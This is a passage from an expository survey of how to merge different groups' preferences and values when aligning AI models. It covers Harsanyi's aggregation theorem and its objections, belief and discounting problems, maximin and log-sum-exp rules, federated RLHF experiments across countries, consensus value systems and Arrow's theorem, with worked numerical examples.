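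Asking people to choose the best of three responses can help in a similar way. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that these choices can identify a model in which people's scores for different responses are correlated, whereas pairwise choices cannot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about DPO. Halpern and colleagues also mention that the time people take to answer may indicate how strong their preferences are.

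None of these methods measures how strongly one person cares compared with another. If we multiplied all of someone's weights by ten, she would answer each of Ge and colleagues' ordinary comparisons the same way. We can learn from two questions that she cares more about facts than about warmth, but we can say she cares as much overall as her neighbour only because we assume that every list of weights has length 1. That assumption is itself a normalisation, and the developer has to defend it on moral grounds.

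### When groups mean different things by the same value

Merging value systems raises another difficulty when the groups' groundings differ. Suppose one group takes respect mainly to mean answering the patient's questions, another takes it to mean deferring to her relatives, and they also disagree about what comforts her. Each row below gives the weight of a value and how well each option serves it.

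| Group and value | Weight | Ask | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, respect | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| First group, comfort | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second group, respect | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second group, comfort | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |

Both groups score Ask 5.5 and Family 4.5, so both prefer Ask. A developer might merge them by averaging the weights and the groundings separately. Respect and comfort then each have a weight of 0.5, and Ask scores 3.5 on both values while Family scores 6.5. The merged system therefore prefers Family, which violates the Pareto condition. This happens because each group set its weights with its own meanings of the values in mind, but the merged system applies averaged weights to averaged meanings.

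Adding the finished scores avoids the mistake and keeps Ask ahead by 5.5 to 4.5, but we can no longer explain the merged model's choice in terms of respect or comfort. Where people can recognise the difference in meaning, it is better to split respect into two values, "respect as answering" and "respect as deference", each with its own grounding. Each group then puts zero weight on the meaning it doesn't use. If comfort is split as well, averaging the weights again gives 5.5 to 4.5.

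To do this, the developer first has to notice that the meanings differ. They can find out by asking each group which option better serves each value. The coherence measure that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use would also show the difference. Whichever way a common grounding ranks the two options on respect, one group agrees and the other disagrees, so its coherence is only 0.5.

### Harsanyi's theorem

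Adding scores may look like one arbitrary choice among many. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that it is the only choice for anyone who accepts a few conditions about gambles. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem in a form that suits AI systems. Its first premise is that each group's preferences, and the merged system's, satisfy the expected-utility axioms:

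- **Asymmetry.** Nobody prefers both p to q and q to p.
- **Negative transitivity.** If someone doesn't prefer p to q, and doesn't prefer q to r, then she doesn't prefer p to r.
- **Independence.** If someone prefers p to q, she also prefers a gamble between p and r to the same gamble with q in place of p.
- **Continuity.** If someone prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other gamble between them is worse.

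The second premise is *Pareto indifference*. If every group is indifferent between two gambles, so is the merged system. The theorem concludes that the merged utility is a weighted sum of the groups' utilities, plus a constant:

$$V(p) = c + \sum_g w_g V_g(p)$$

The proof has two steps. First, if two gambles give every group the same expected utility, all the groups are indifferent between them. The merged system is then indifferent too, so it must give them the same value. The merged value therefore depends only on the groups' expected utilities and can be written as $V = f(V_1, \dots, V_n)$ for some function $f$.

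Second, a fair coin can decide between two gambles with lists $u$ and $v$. Each group's expected utility for the coin toss is the average of its utilities for the two gambles, and the same holds for the merged system. So $f$ of the average of $u$ and $v$ equals the average of $f(u)$ and $f(v)$. A biased coin gives the same result with weighted averages. The only functions that behave this way are a constant plus a weighted sum of the groups' utilities.

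Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. Pitis prefers it because this would let a merged system give a sociopath's wishes negative weight. If the merged system must also satisfy the Pareto condition, and all the groups share at least one strict preference, the weights can all be zero or more.

The theorem rules out curved formulas, but it doesn't determine the weights or put the groups on a common scale, as normalisation was meant to do. Doubling B's utilities and halving its weight gives the same merged system. In the diagnosis example, Tell, Ask and Family can each win under some choice of positive weights, and all of those choices satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

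Ordinary reward models also don't clearly satisfy the first premise. Developers fit them to people's choices between definite responses, then train the policy to raise the average reward, as if the rewards were utilities that also described people's attitudes to gambles. But those choices don't show whether a person would accept a 10% risk of a terrible answer in exchange for a better typical one.

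### Diamond's and Sen's objections

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the independence axiom as a rule for societies. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a drug. A weighted sum with equal weights gives the same score to treating either patient. By independence, tossing a coin to decide must also get that score. Many people think the coin toss is fairer than giving the dose directly to the first patient, because it gives the second a chance.

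Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of others must follow the rules of rational choice, if anything more strictly than people who choose for themselves. Another common reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. If losing a fair toss is better than being passed over, the two outcomes should have different utilities, and the coin toss can have the higher weighted sum. This answers the objection to the theorem, but only if the groups' models score how a decision was made as well as what was decided.

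The objection is stronger when the claims are slightly unequal. If the first patient's claim is worth 51 points and the second's 49, adding the points always results in the first getting the drug. An assistant that made this kind of decision thousands of times would favour the same group every time, with no compensation for the other.

Amartya Sen objected that a sum of utilities doesn't reflect how they are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest, so their sums are equal. Harsanyi answered that utility already accounts for need. An extra pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so the sum is higher if the poor person gets it. He thought that giving extra weight to people with low utility would count need twice.

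Sen's deeper objection, which John Weymark later developed, is that expected utility may not measure how well off people are. Suppose everyone is cautious about risk, so that each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. One option gives two people well-being of 4 each, and another gives them 9 and 0. The first has more total utility (2 + 2 against 3 + 0), but the second has more total well-being (9 against 8). Adding utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, can therefore fail to maximise total well-being, which is the utilitarian aim. Pitis points out that many functions represent the same preferences, and that the sum is special only for those that also value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for something are a good measure of how much it matters to them. That is plausible for one person's choices, but it doesn't follow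 that a cautious person and a bold one care equally about the things they would take equal risks for.

### When the groups hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what will happen. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows what changes if they don't. In its example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

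If the robot always halves the cake, both get 20. But both would rather agree in advance that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by their own beliefs. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot give them both an expected 27. It halves the cake if the weights are roughly equal, and otherwise gives the same person all of it whatever the colour.

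Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy, one that cannot do better for one group by that group's own lights without doing worse for another, must shift its weights as events unfold. After a series of observations $o$, the weight on group $g$ is proportional to

$$w_g \times P_g(o)$$

where $w_g$ is its starting weight and $P_g(o)$ is the probability that the group gave to those observations in advance, given what the system did. In the cake example, starting from equal weights, a red cake moves the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her everything is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for halving the cake.

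The proof relies on the system being able to choose between policies at random, which makes the set of possible pairs of expected utilities convex. Every Pareto-optimal point in that set therefore maximises some weighted sum of the two groups' initial expected utilities. Each group's initial expected utility is an average over possible observations, weighted by that group's own probabilities. Once an observation $o$ arrives, only the terms for $o$ still matter, and each group's term is multiplied by $P_g(o)$, the probability that group assigned to $o$. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) contains an earlier version of the result, and in both papers it extends to more than two parties.

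The weights can shift drastically. Suppose subgroup A expects 80% of patients to cope well after hearing everything, and B expects 30%. The assistant tells ten patients everything and eight cope well. If A and B began with equal weights, A's weight is now about 209 times B's. Because B was wrong about a fact, the merged system now gives almost no weight to B's values in every later decision, including those that have nothing to do with how patients cope.

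Both groups would accept these terms in advance because each expects to be right, but their beliefs can't both be accurate. Alice and Bob together expect 54 points from a cake that can never yield more than 40. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, and it is a good reason not to treat the Pareto condition as binding when beliefs differ. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree, which may be realistic for two states but is less so for groups of annotators who have never met.

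Pitis favours using one set of probabilities for everyone, such as the system's own, at least when the system is better informed. Fixed weights then work again, but it is difficult to separate people's beliefs from their values. Someone who picks Family may value family authority, or may think that bad news makes patients die sooner, and a reward model fitted to her picks gives the same score in either case.

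### When the groups discount the future differently

A *discount factor* is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step is worth 0.9 now. Suppose a patient group has a discount factor of 0.9, an impatient group has 0.5, and the merged system weights them equally. The system can choose a reward of 1 now or 1.35 one step later, and both groups value the reward equally apart from timing.

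| Choice | Patient group | Impatient group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.35 one step later | 1.215 | 0.675 | 0.945 |
| 1 after ten steps | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| 1.35 after eleven steps | 0.424 | 0.001 | 0.212 |

The system takes a reward of 1 now over 1.35 one step later. Offered the same choice ten steps ahead, it plans to wait for the 1.35, because the impatient group cares about neither reward that far off and the patient group's preference decides. Once the ten steps have passed, the system abandons that plan and takes the 1. Neither group would ever reverse its choice like this, since the patient group always waits and the impatient group never does.

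Pitis gives an example of the harm such reversals can do. A system combines a preference for playing, which is worth 0.5 each time with a discount factor of 0.5, and a preference for working, which is worth 0.3 each time with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever 1.00. The best plan, at 3.20, is to play once and then work forever, so the system plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same calculation and plays again, and it ends up playing forever, the least valuable of the three plans.

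He proves that no fixed merge can satisfy Harsanyi's premises and three further conditions when the groups' discount factors may differ. The merge must work for any preferences the groups might have, give each group some influence, and satisfy *dynamic consistency*, meaning that the system's ranking today of tomorrow's plans matches the ranking it will have tomorrow. If the first group is indifferent between two plans and the second is not, the merged system's preference between them comes from the second group alone, so the system must discount at the second group's rate. Swapping the groups shows that it must also discount at the first group's rate, which is impossible when the two rates differ.

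The solution is to multiply each group's weight by that group's discount factor after each step. In the play example, the weights after one round of play are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working straight away is then worth 2.70, while playing again and then working is worth 2.68, so the system keeps to its plan.

The merged reward now depends on what has happened since the start, so the same action in the same situation can earn different rewards. An ordinary reward function in reinforcement learning is *Markovian*, which means it depends only on the current situation and action. To track the history, the system needs to store only one extra number per group.

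The moral drawback may be larger. After ten steps, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 leave the patient group with about 357 times the impatient group's weight. The system is consistent only because people's initial preferences govern everything that follows. Pitis suggests a compromise, *historical discounting*, in which current weights gradually replace old ones. He tested it on a version of the play example in which the wish to play shifted over ten steps towards valuing only occasional play. By the original planner's standards, keeping all of the old weights at each step was worth 3.200, keeping 90% was worth 3.105, and keeping none was worth 2.635. At 90%, the system still moved to playing once every ten steps.

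Discounting hardly matters for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but it does for an agent that runs for months or a system that serves people who are not yet born.

### What a single reward cannot express

A developer might reject the sum and choose another merged objective. One option is *maximin*, which judges a policy by how well the worst-off group does. Another is strict priority, which serves one group first and considers the next only to break ties. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that such objectives can almost never be written as a single reward function and trained on as usual.

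Suppose a rule ranks policies by the total discounted reward each group can expect, with the same discount factor for every group. If one Markovian reward function ranks all the policies in the same way, then some weighted sum of the groups' rewards does too. So a single Markovian reward function can't represent any rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum. This result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but doesn't follow from it, because his theorem covers a finite set of outcomes and every possible gamble over them, whereas a system acting in an environment may face infinitely many histories and can bring about only some gambles over them.

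A weighted sum can't reproduce maximin. Suppose one policy gives the first group 2 and the second group 0, another does the reverse, and a third chooses between them with equal probability, so that each group can expect 1. Maximin scores the first two policies at 0 and the third at 1. Any weighted sum scores the third at the average of the other two, so it can't rank the third above both. A weighted sum can't reproduce strict priority for the first group either. Any positive weight on the second group, however small, lets a large enough gain for that group outweigh a tiny loss for the first, and a weight of zero stops the second group from breaking ties.

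The same result covers objectives with thresholds, such as maximising one group's reward once another's has reached a minimum. The exceptions are cases where a single reward works because one group's reward alone determines how the policies rank. This happens under maximin if the same group is worst off under every policy. It happens under strict priority if the lower-ranked rewards are constant, or if they rank the policies in the same order as the top one or in exactly the reverse order.

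Skalse and Abate's result concerns the ranking of all policies, which demands more of a reward function than making one policy the best. If a developer already knows which policy she wants, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward function will make it the best. But she would rarely need to train a system if she could already write down its ideal behaviour. Training in complex settings also tends to stop short of the best policy, so the reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly too. A developer who wants maximin or strict priority therefore has to keep the groups' rewards separate throughout training and use an algorithm designed for multiple rewards.

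## Compromises between the average group and the worst-off group

A weighted sum can favor an option that one group finds terrible. In the diagnosis example, Tell has the highest total although subgroup B scores it only 1 out of 10. Maximin selects the option whose lowest score from any group is highest. The lowest scores are 1 for Tell, 3 for Ask and 0 for Family, so maximin selects Ask.

Other rules lie between the sum and maximin. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a family of them called log-sum-exp, after the operations in the formula. With group shares as weights, an option's merged score is

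$$M_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \sum_g w_g\, e^{\alpha r_g}$$

Here $r_g$ is group $g$'s score, $w_g$ is its share of people, and the developer chooses $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is very negative, the lowest score dominates the sum and the result approaches the minimum. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the exponential is almost a straight line and the result is close to the ordinary average. If $\alpha$ is large and positive, the highest score dominates.

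| α | Tell | Ask | Family | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| −1 | 2.05 | 4.19 | 0.91 | Ask |
| −0.1 | 5.70 | 5.86 | 3.80 | Ask |
| 0 (average) | 6.60 | 6.25 | 4.60 | Tell |
| 1 | 9.29 | 8.96 | 8.64 | Tell |
| +∞ (maximum) | 10 | 10 | 10 | Tie |

The winner changes when $\alpha$ is about −0.07, so a slight concern for the worst-off group is enough to overturn the choice made by summing the scores. But the size of $\alpha$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the scores. If the groups scored from 0 to 100, the winner would change at −0.007.

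Only negative values of $\alpha$ favour equality. Suppose one option gives two equally large groups 1 each and another gives them 0 and 2. The equal option scores 1 at any $\alpha$, while the unequal one scores 0.57 at $\alpha = -1$ and 1.43 at $\alpha = 1$. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) list the Pigou-Dalton principle among the family's guarantees. The principle requires that a transfer that narrows the gap between two groups never lowers the merged score, but this fails for every positive $\alpha$.

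The *Nash product* multiplies the groups' scores. Tell gets 10 × 1 × 9 = 90, Ask gets 5 × 10 × 3 = 150 and Family gets 0, so Ask wins again. Ask also wins if we raise each score to the power of the group's share. Only proportional changes matter, so raising one group's score from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 5 to 10. A zero from any one group rules an option out, however highly the others score it.

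### Why the zero point matters

If we add 5 to each of B's scores, B rates Tell 6, Ask 15 and Family 11. B's preferences and the gaps between its scores stay the same. Every weighted total rises by 1.75, so the sum still picks Tell. But maximin now picks Tell too, because Tell's lowest score has risen from 1 to 6 while Ask's is still 3, from C. The Nash product also switches to Tell, by 540 to 225.

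The sum depends only on differences within each group's scores, but maximin requires comparing the groups' levels to identify the worst-off group.

| Change to one group's scores | Sum | Maximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | Same winner | Winner can change | Winner can change |
| Multiplying by a positive number | Winner can change | Winner can change | Same winner |

This is a serious problem for ordinary reward models, because the Bradley-Terry formula does not determine the constant added to all of a model's scores. Two developers could fit equally good models to the same choices and get different winners from maximin.

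Range normalisation does fix a zero for each group, but each option here is some group's worst, so its lowest score and the product of its scores are both 0. Both rules therefore produce a three-way tie.

It is better to set zero at an outcome that is meaningful to the groups. The product comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which each party counts only its gain over what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose that without an agreement the doctors would follow their old practice, which A scores 4, B scores 0 and C scores 2. The gains from Tell are then 6, 1 and 7, with a product of 42. The gains from Ask are 1, 10 and 1, with a product of 10. Family is ruled out because A would prefer the old practice to it, so Tell wins. A hospital that could choose what counts as the old practice could often choose the winner.

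Maximin also gives groups a reason to exaggerate their complaints. If C reported 0 for Ask instead of 3, the winner would be Tell, which C scores 9. Park and colleagues study misreporting by annotators who spread probability over several answers instead of picking one. They design charges that make honest reporting each annotator's best strategy. It is less clear how a developer would charge a subgroup.

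### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, the 2024 paper that gave the impossibility result above, turned maximin into a training method. The method fits one reward model per group and trains the policy on the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst. In tests on the language models GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, the paper reported that win rates rose by more than 16% on average over ordinary RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without harming the majority.

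Maximin can give a different result when it is applied to policies that mix answers rather than to single answers. Ask gives every group a score of at least 3. A policy that chooses Tell 36.7% of the time, Ask 49.7% and Family 13.6% gives every group an expected score of 6.15, and no other policy has a higher minimum. Training can find such a mix by shifting weight towards whichever group has the lowest expected score. The weights settle at 3/13 for A and 5/13 each for B and C, where all three options have the same weighted total.

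That policy would be strange in a hospital, though, because two patients with the same diagnosis and wishes could get different treatment based on a random draw. The mix raises the lowest score from 3 under Ask to an expected 6.15 and lowers B's, but the verdicts don't follow from any principle about patients.

Ramesh and colleagues applied the worst-group idea to DPO in the same year, weighting groups according to how badly the model fits their preferences. According to Srewa and colleagues, both methods concentrate each update on one group and discard what the others contribute. That is a fair criticism of maximin itself, which would choose an option that raises the worst-off group from 3 to 3.1 even if everyone else fell from 9 to 3.1.

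### An experiment with countries as groups

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several merge rules in the same training set-up. Each group was a country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. The dataset contains 2,554 multiple-choice questions on politics, religion, technology and other topics, and includes the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer.

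The team trained Gemma-2B-it, a small language model from Google. In one task the model had to give each answer a probability, and in the other it had to rank the answers, in both cases according to what "a typical group" would choose. Training went as follows:

1. The model answers a batch of questions.
2. For each country, the preference predictor from *PluralLLM* estimates how people there would answer and scores how closely the model matches.
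3. A central server merges the countries' scores on each question into one reward, without seeing their raw data.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), updates the model to raise that reward.

The server used the minimum, the maximum, the average or an adaptive rule that the team designed. Six scores measured how well the model matched a country, and each served in turn as the training reward. Three of them compare rankings: Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of answers in the same order; a "Borda" score; and exact match. Unlike the voting rule of the same name, the Borda score for four answers gives 0.4 for getting the first answer right, 0.3 for the second, 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth.

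The table below shows results for the ranking task, measured by Borda score. Each cell contains the fairness index, the average score across countries, and the worst-served country's score. The fairness index is 1 when all countries have equal scores.

| Training reward | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.81 / 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.81 / 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.82 / 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.88 / 0.53 / 0.44 |
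| Borda | 0.95 / 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.91 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.92 / 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.89 / 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.54 / 0.44 |

A model trained only on population-averaged answers had 0.87, 0.50 and 0.41.

Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule with the Borda reward, which produced the best fairness index and average. But plain averaging did better for the worst-served country, with a score of 0.47 against 0.45. In their discussion, they report a minimum of 0.61 for the adaptive rule, but their table shows that 0.61 is its average.

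With the other two rewards, the maximum rule came first or joint first on all three figures. This rule rewards the model only for pleasing the best-served country on each question, so it is unclear why it would help the worst-served one. The table has one result per setting and no margins of error, and chance variation between training runs may explain much of the difference.

The minimum rule never produced the highest score for the worst-served country, possibly because it determines which country is worst served separately for each question. If France is worst served on one question and Kenya on the next, the rule doesn't concentrate on the country with the lowest overall score.

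In the probability task, the team measured the Wasserstein distance, which is how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the model's answer into the country's. With this distance as the training reward, the average distance fell from 0.10 to 0.05 under the adaptive, minimum and average rules and to 0.03 under the maximum rule. The worst-served country's distance was 0.06 under the first three rules and 0.07 under the maximum rule. All four rules had a fairness index of 0.98 or 0.99.

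### Does the adaptive rule favour the worst-served group?

The adaptive rule gives each group a weight that depends on $h_g$, its past score:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}, \qquad \text{reward} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

A country whose past score is 0.05 lower than another's gets about 1.65 times the weight, so the rule favours groups that the model has served badly.

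But it doesn't favour the group that a particular answer serves worst. The weights appear in the exponents, and because they are positive, the reward is higher when the groups' scores are unequal, for the same average score. Suppose two groups have the same past score, so that each has a weight of 0.5. An answer that scores 0.8 with one group and 0.2 with the other earns a reward of 0.261, while an answer that scores 0.5 with both earns 0.250. When there are many groups, the weights are so small that this effect nearly disappears, and the formula is close to an ordinary weighted average.

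In the 2025 experiment the weights may often have had no effect at all. The server switched to a plain average whenever the fairness index reached 0.9. Before any reward training, the index was already 0.98 for Wasserstein distance and 0.97 for cosine similarity, another measure of how close two sets of probabilities are. If the server used the same measure for the index as for the reward, the adaptive rule was a plain average from the start. The results fit that explanation. With the cosine reward, the adaptive and average rules had the same fairness index on the KL (0.89), Kendall (0.88) and Borda (0.89) measures. (KL is a further measure of distance between probabilities.)

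Two of the rewards were also distances, so lower values meant a better match. Used as written, they would have trained the model to move away from every country and given the worst-served country the least weight. Since the distances fell, the code presumably reversed the sign at some point. It is unclear which country the "minimum" selected for these two rewards.

The 2026 follow-up corrected the formulas by using 1 minus the distance, and raised the threshold to 0.99. It also tested three small language models on two datasets. The adaptive rule usually did better than before, but not always for the worst-served group, whose scores were:

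| Task and model | Before reward training | Adaptive | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities: Gemma | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Countries, probabilities: Llama | 0.781 | 0.834 | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| Countries, probabilities: Qwen | 0.724 | 0.809 | 0.786 | 0.706 |
| US groups, rankings: Gemma | 0.318 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.309 |
| US groups, rankings: Llama | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.294 | 0.270 |
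| US groups, rankings: Qwen | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.210 |

The paper's largest gain over plain averaging is 28%, for Gemma's rankings of the countries' answers (0.461 against 0.359). But Gemma scored 0.434 before the team trained it, so the gain over the original model was only about 6%. Both experiments also measured success against PluralLLM's predictions, which had supplied the training reward. The team did not ask people in the worst-served country whether the final model suited them better.

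### Equal scores and fairness

For each question, the fairness index is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\text{standard deviation}/\text{mean})^2}$$

and the reported figure is the average over questions. If two groups score 0.9 and 0.6, the index is 0.96. If both score 0.2, it is 1, although both groups are far worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, because making some people worse off and nobody better off can count as an improvement.

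In the experiment, when the team trained the probability model with exact match as the reward, the exact-match fairness index was 1.00 under all four merge rules. But the models served the countries equally badly, getting a country's ranking fully right less than a third of the time.

Two groups can also have equal scores on a question that matters much more to one of them. For example, a model could match two countries equally well on a question about religious law that governs daily life in one and hardly affects anyone in the other. The worst-served group's score is more informative than the index, since it can't improve merely because other groups do worse.

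### Merging value systems by least distance

Scores also leave out the reasons behind a group's preferences. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, merge whole value systems by choosing the one closest to everyone's. They merge the groundings first and the weights on the values second. For each entry, such as how far divorce serves a given value, they look for the consensus $x$ that minimises

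$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - x|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $x_i$ is member $i$'s own figure and $w_i$ is that member's influence. (The full method adds up the distances over all the entries before taking the root.) The exponent $p$ determines how much large disagreements count.

For example, the four friends choosing between a private car and car sharing rate the private car's safety 7, 3, 3 and 1.

| p | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
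|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| ∞ | 4 | 8 | 3 |

At $p = 1$, which Lera-Leri and colleagues call utilitarian, the consensus is the median. At $p = 2$ it is the mean, and at $p = \infty$, the egalitarian end, it is halfway between the lowest and highest ratings. Values of $p$ in between give intermediate results, such as 3.87 at $p = 3$.

Distance has a natural zero, since a person whose own view becomes the consensus gives up nothing. This avoids maximin's problem with arbitrary constants. But the method assumes that two people equally far from the consensus are equally badly off, even if one is making a minor concession and the other is giving up something sacred.

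Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrated the method with data from the European Values Study covering 34 countries. They used two values, religiosity and permissiveness, and two acts, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. A country's weight on religiosity was the share of its respondents who called religion important. Its groundings were the average opinions of its religious and non-religious respondents about each act, on a scale from −1 to 1.

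Multiplying the merged weights by the merged groundings gives an overall score for each act:

| Countries' influence | p | Weight on religiosity | Adoption | Divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.504 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
| By population | 1 | 0.444 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Either | ∞ | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

At $p = 1$, the consensus rejects adoption if all countries count equally and accepts it if they count in proportion to population. At $p = \infty$, the "egalitarian" consensus, population makes no difference. The weight on religiosity is then 0.58, halfway between the two outliers, Georgia at 0.94 and the Czech Republic at 0.22, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it.

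The same $p$ can also have different effects in the two steps. When each group's influence depends on its population, $p = 2.5$ gives groundings closer to the egalitarian result but weights slightly closer to the utilitarian one. Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to set $p$ separately for each step.

Merging groundings and weights separately causes a more basic fault. At $p = 2$, the method averages each of them, as in the earlier example of respect and comfort, where both groups preferred Ask but the merged system preferred Family. With two equal groups, $p = \infty$ gives the same averages, so the method can violate the Pareto condition even at its most egalitarian setting.

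### Several agreements instead of one

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues object to forcing a single consensus on people who may not accept it. In their method, people can refuse to move too far, and the result may be several merged value systems, each shared by a different set of people. It works like this:

1. Each person starts with a value system and two limits, one for disagreement about groundings and one for disagreement about weights.
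2. The method links two people if their disagreements are within both people's limits.
3. In each round, people move towards those they are linked to, while their original views pull them back. The pull is stronger on values they weigh heavily.
4. After each round, the method drops links between people who have moved too far apart and adds links between people who have come close enough.
5. Under some technical conditions, everyone in a connected group ends up with the same value system, which is the best compromise for that group.

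Each person's pull is proportional to $1/(1-\omega)^2$, where $\omega$ is their weight on the value in question. The four friends' weights on safety are 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If all four ended up in one group, they would settle on a safety rating of 3.05 for the private car, because the second friend, who rated it 3, would have four times the pull of the first. This method accounts for how much each friend cares about safety, but it gives enormous power to single-minded people. Someone with a weight of 0.99 on safety would have 6,400 times the first friend's pull.

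The limits also don't fully protect people from agreements they would refuse. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that an agreement must lie within every member's limits, but their procedure checks the distance between people's current positions, which may have moved from where they started. Suppose four people with equal weights start at 1, 3, 5 and 7 and will each accept a gap of up to 2.5. Each is 2 points from the next, so they can merge step by step until all four settle on 4, which is 3 points from where two of them began.

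The team tried the method on the value systems of 876 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality that had asked people about six energy policies in 2020. The five values included cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination. The team also used the European Values Study, this time with 36 countries. Nobody had stated limits, so the researchers gave everyone the same ones, taken from the quartiles of the distances between people or between countries.

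| Limits | Groups of residents | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Second quartile | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | Not run |

With the tightest limits, the residents formed one large group and many small ones, often of a single person. The researchers preferred the eight-group result because it balanced fit and simplicity. Becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands was the first choice of some of these groups and the last choice of another.

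When the countries were divided into two groups, one was mainly eastern European, plus Italy and Portugal, and the other was mainly western European. In one group's agreement, adoption scored −0.62 under religiosity and −0.38 under permissiveness, while in the other's it scored 0.11 and 0.32. Lera-Leri and colleagues' country data suggest that the negative scores belong to the eastern group, but Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues attribute them to the western group.

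They report that people were generally closer to their own group's agreement than to a single consensus from Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. Using more groups almost guarantees this, since 876 groups of one person each would fit everyone perfectly. They also measured closeness with the same function their method maximises.

Several agreements are useful if each group can live under its own. The researchers suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas if people who agree also live near one another. But having two agreements for Europe doesn't settle whether a Europe-wide system should approve of adoption by same-sex couples. In the hospital, if the patient belongs to one group and her relatives to another, the assistant still has to act on one of the two agreements.

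## Letting the value models vote

Adding scores, or finding the worst-off group, requires comparing one group's numbers with another's, but voting requires only each group's order of preference. In the diagnosis example, subgroup A's model ranks Tell over Ask over Family, B's ranks Ask over Family over Tell, and C's ranks Family over Tell over Ask. Rescaling the scores doesn't change these rankings, so the developer can weight them by each subgroup's share of people and count them without a common scale.

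| Contest | Who prefers the first option | Share | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell against Ask | A and C | 65% | 0.30 |
| Ask against Family | A and B | 75% | 0.50 |
| Family against Tell | B and C | 60% | 0.20 |

Each subgroup is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle. Whatever the assistant does, at least 60% of people would prefer one particular alternative.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer way of counting won't remove the difficulty. His theorem covers rules that turn a finite number of rankings of three or more options into one merged ranking. No such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

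- **Any rankings.** The rule works whatever rankings the subgroups hold.
- **A full ranking.** The merged ranking compares every pair of options and has no cycles.
- **The Pareto condition.** The merged ranking respects unanimous preferences.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The merged order of two options depends only on how the subgroups order those two.
- **No dictator.** No subgroup gets its way on every pair regardless of the others.

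The diagnosis example contains the central step of the proof. A set of subgroups is decisive if the merged ranking matches their preference whenever they all agree on a pair. By the Pareto condition, the set of all subgroups is decisive. Suppose A and B are decisive without C. Both prefer Ask to Family, so the merged ranking puts Ask above Family. If it also puts Ask above Tell, it matches B's preference on that pair and goes against A and C. If it doesn't, Tell is at least level with Ask and therefore above Family, which matches A's preference and goes against B and C.

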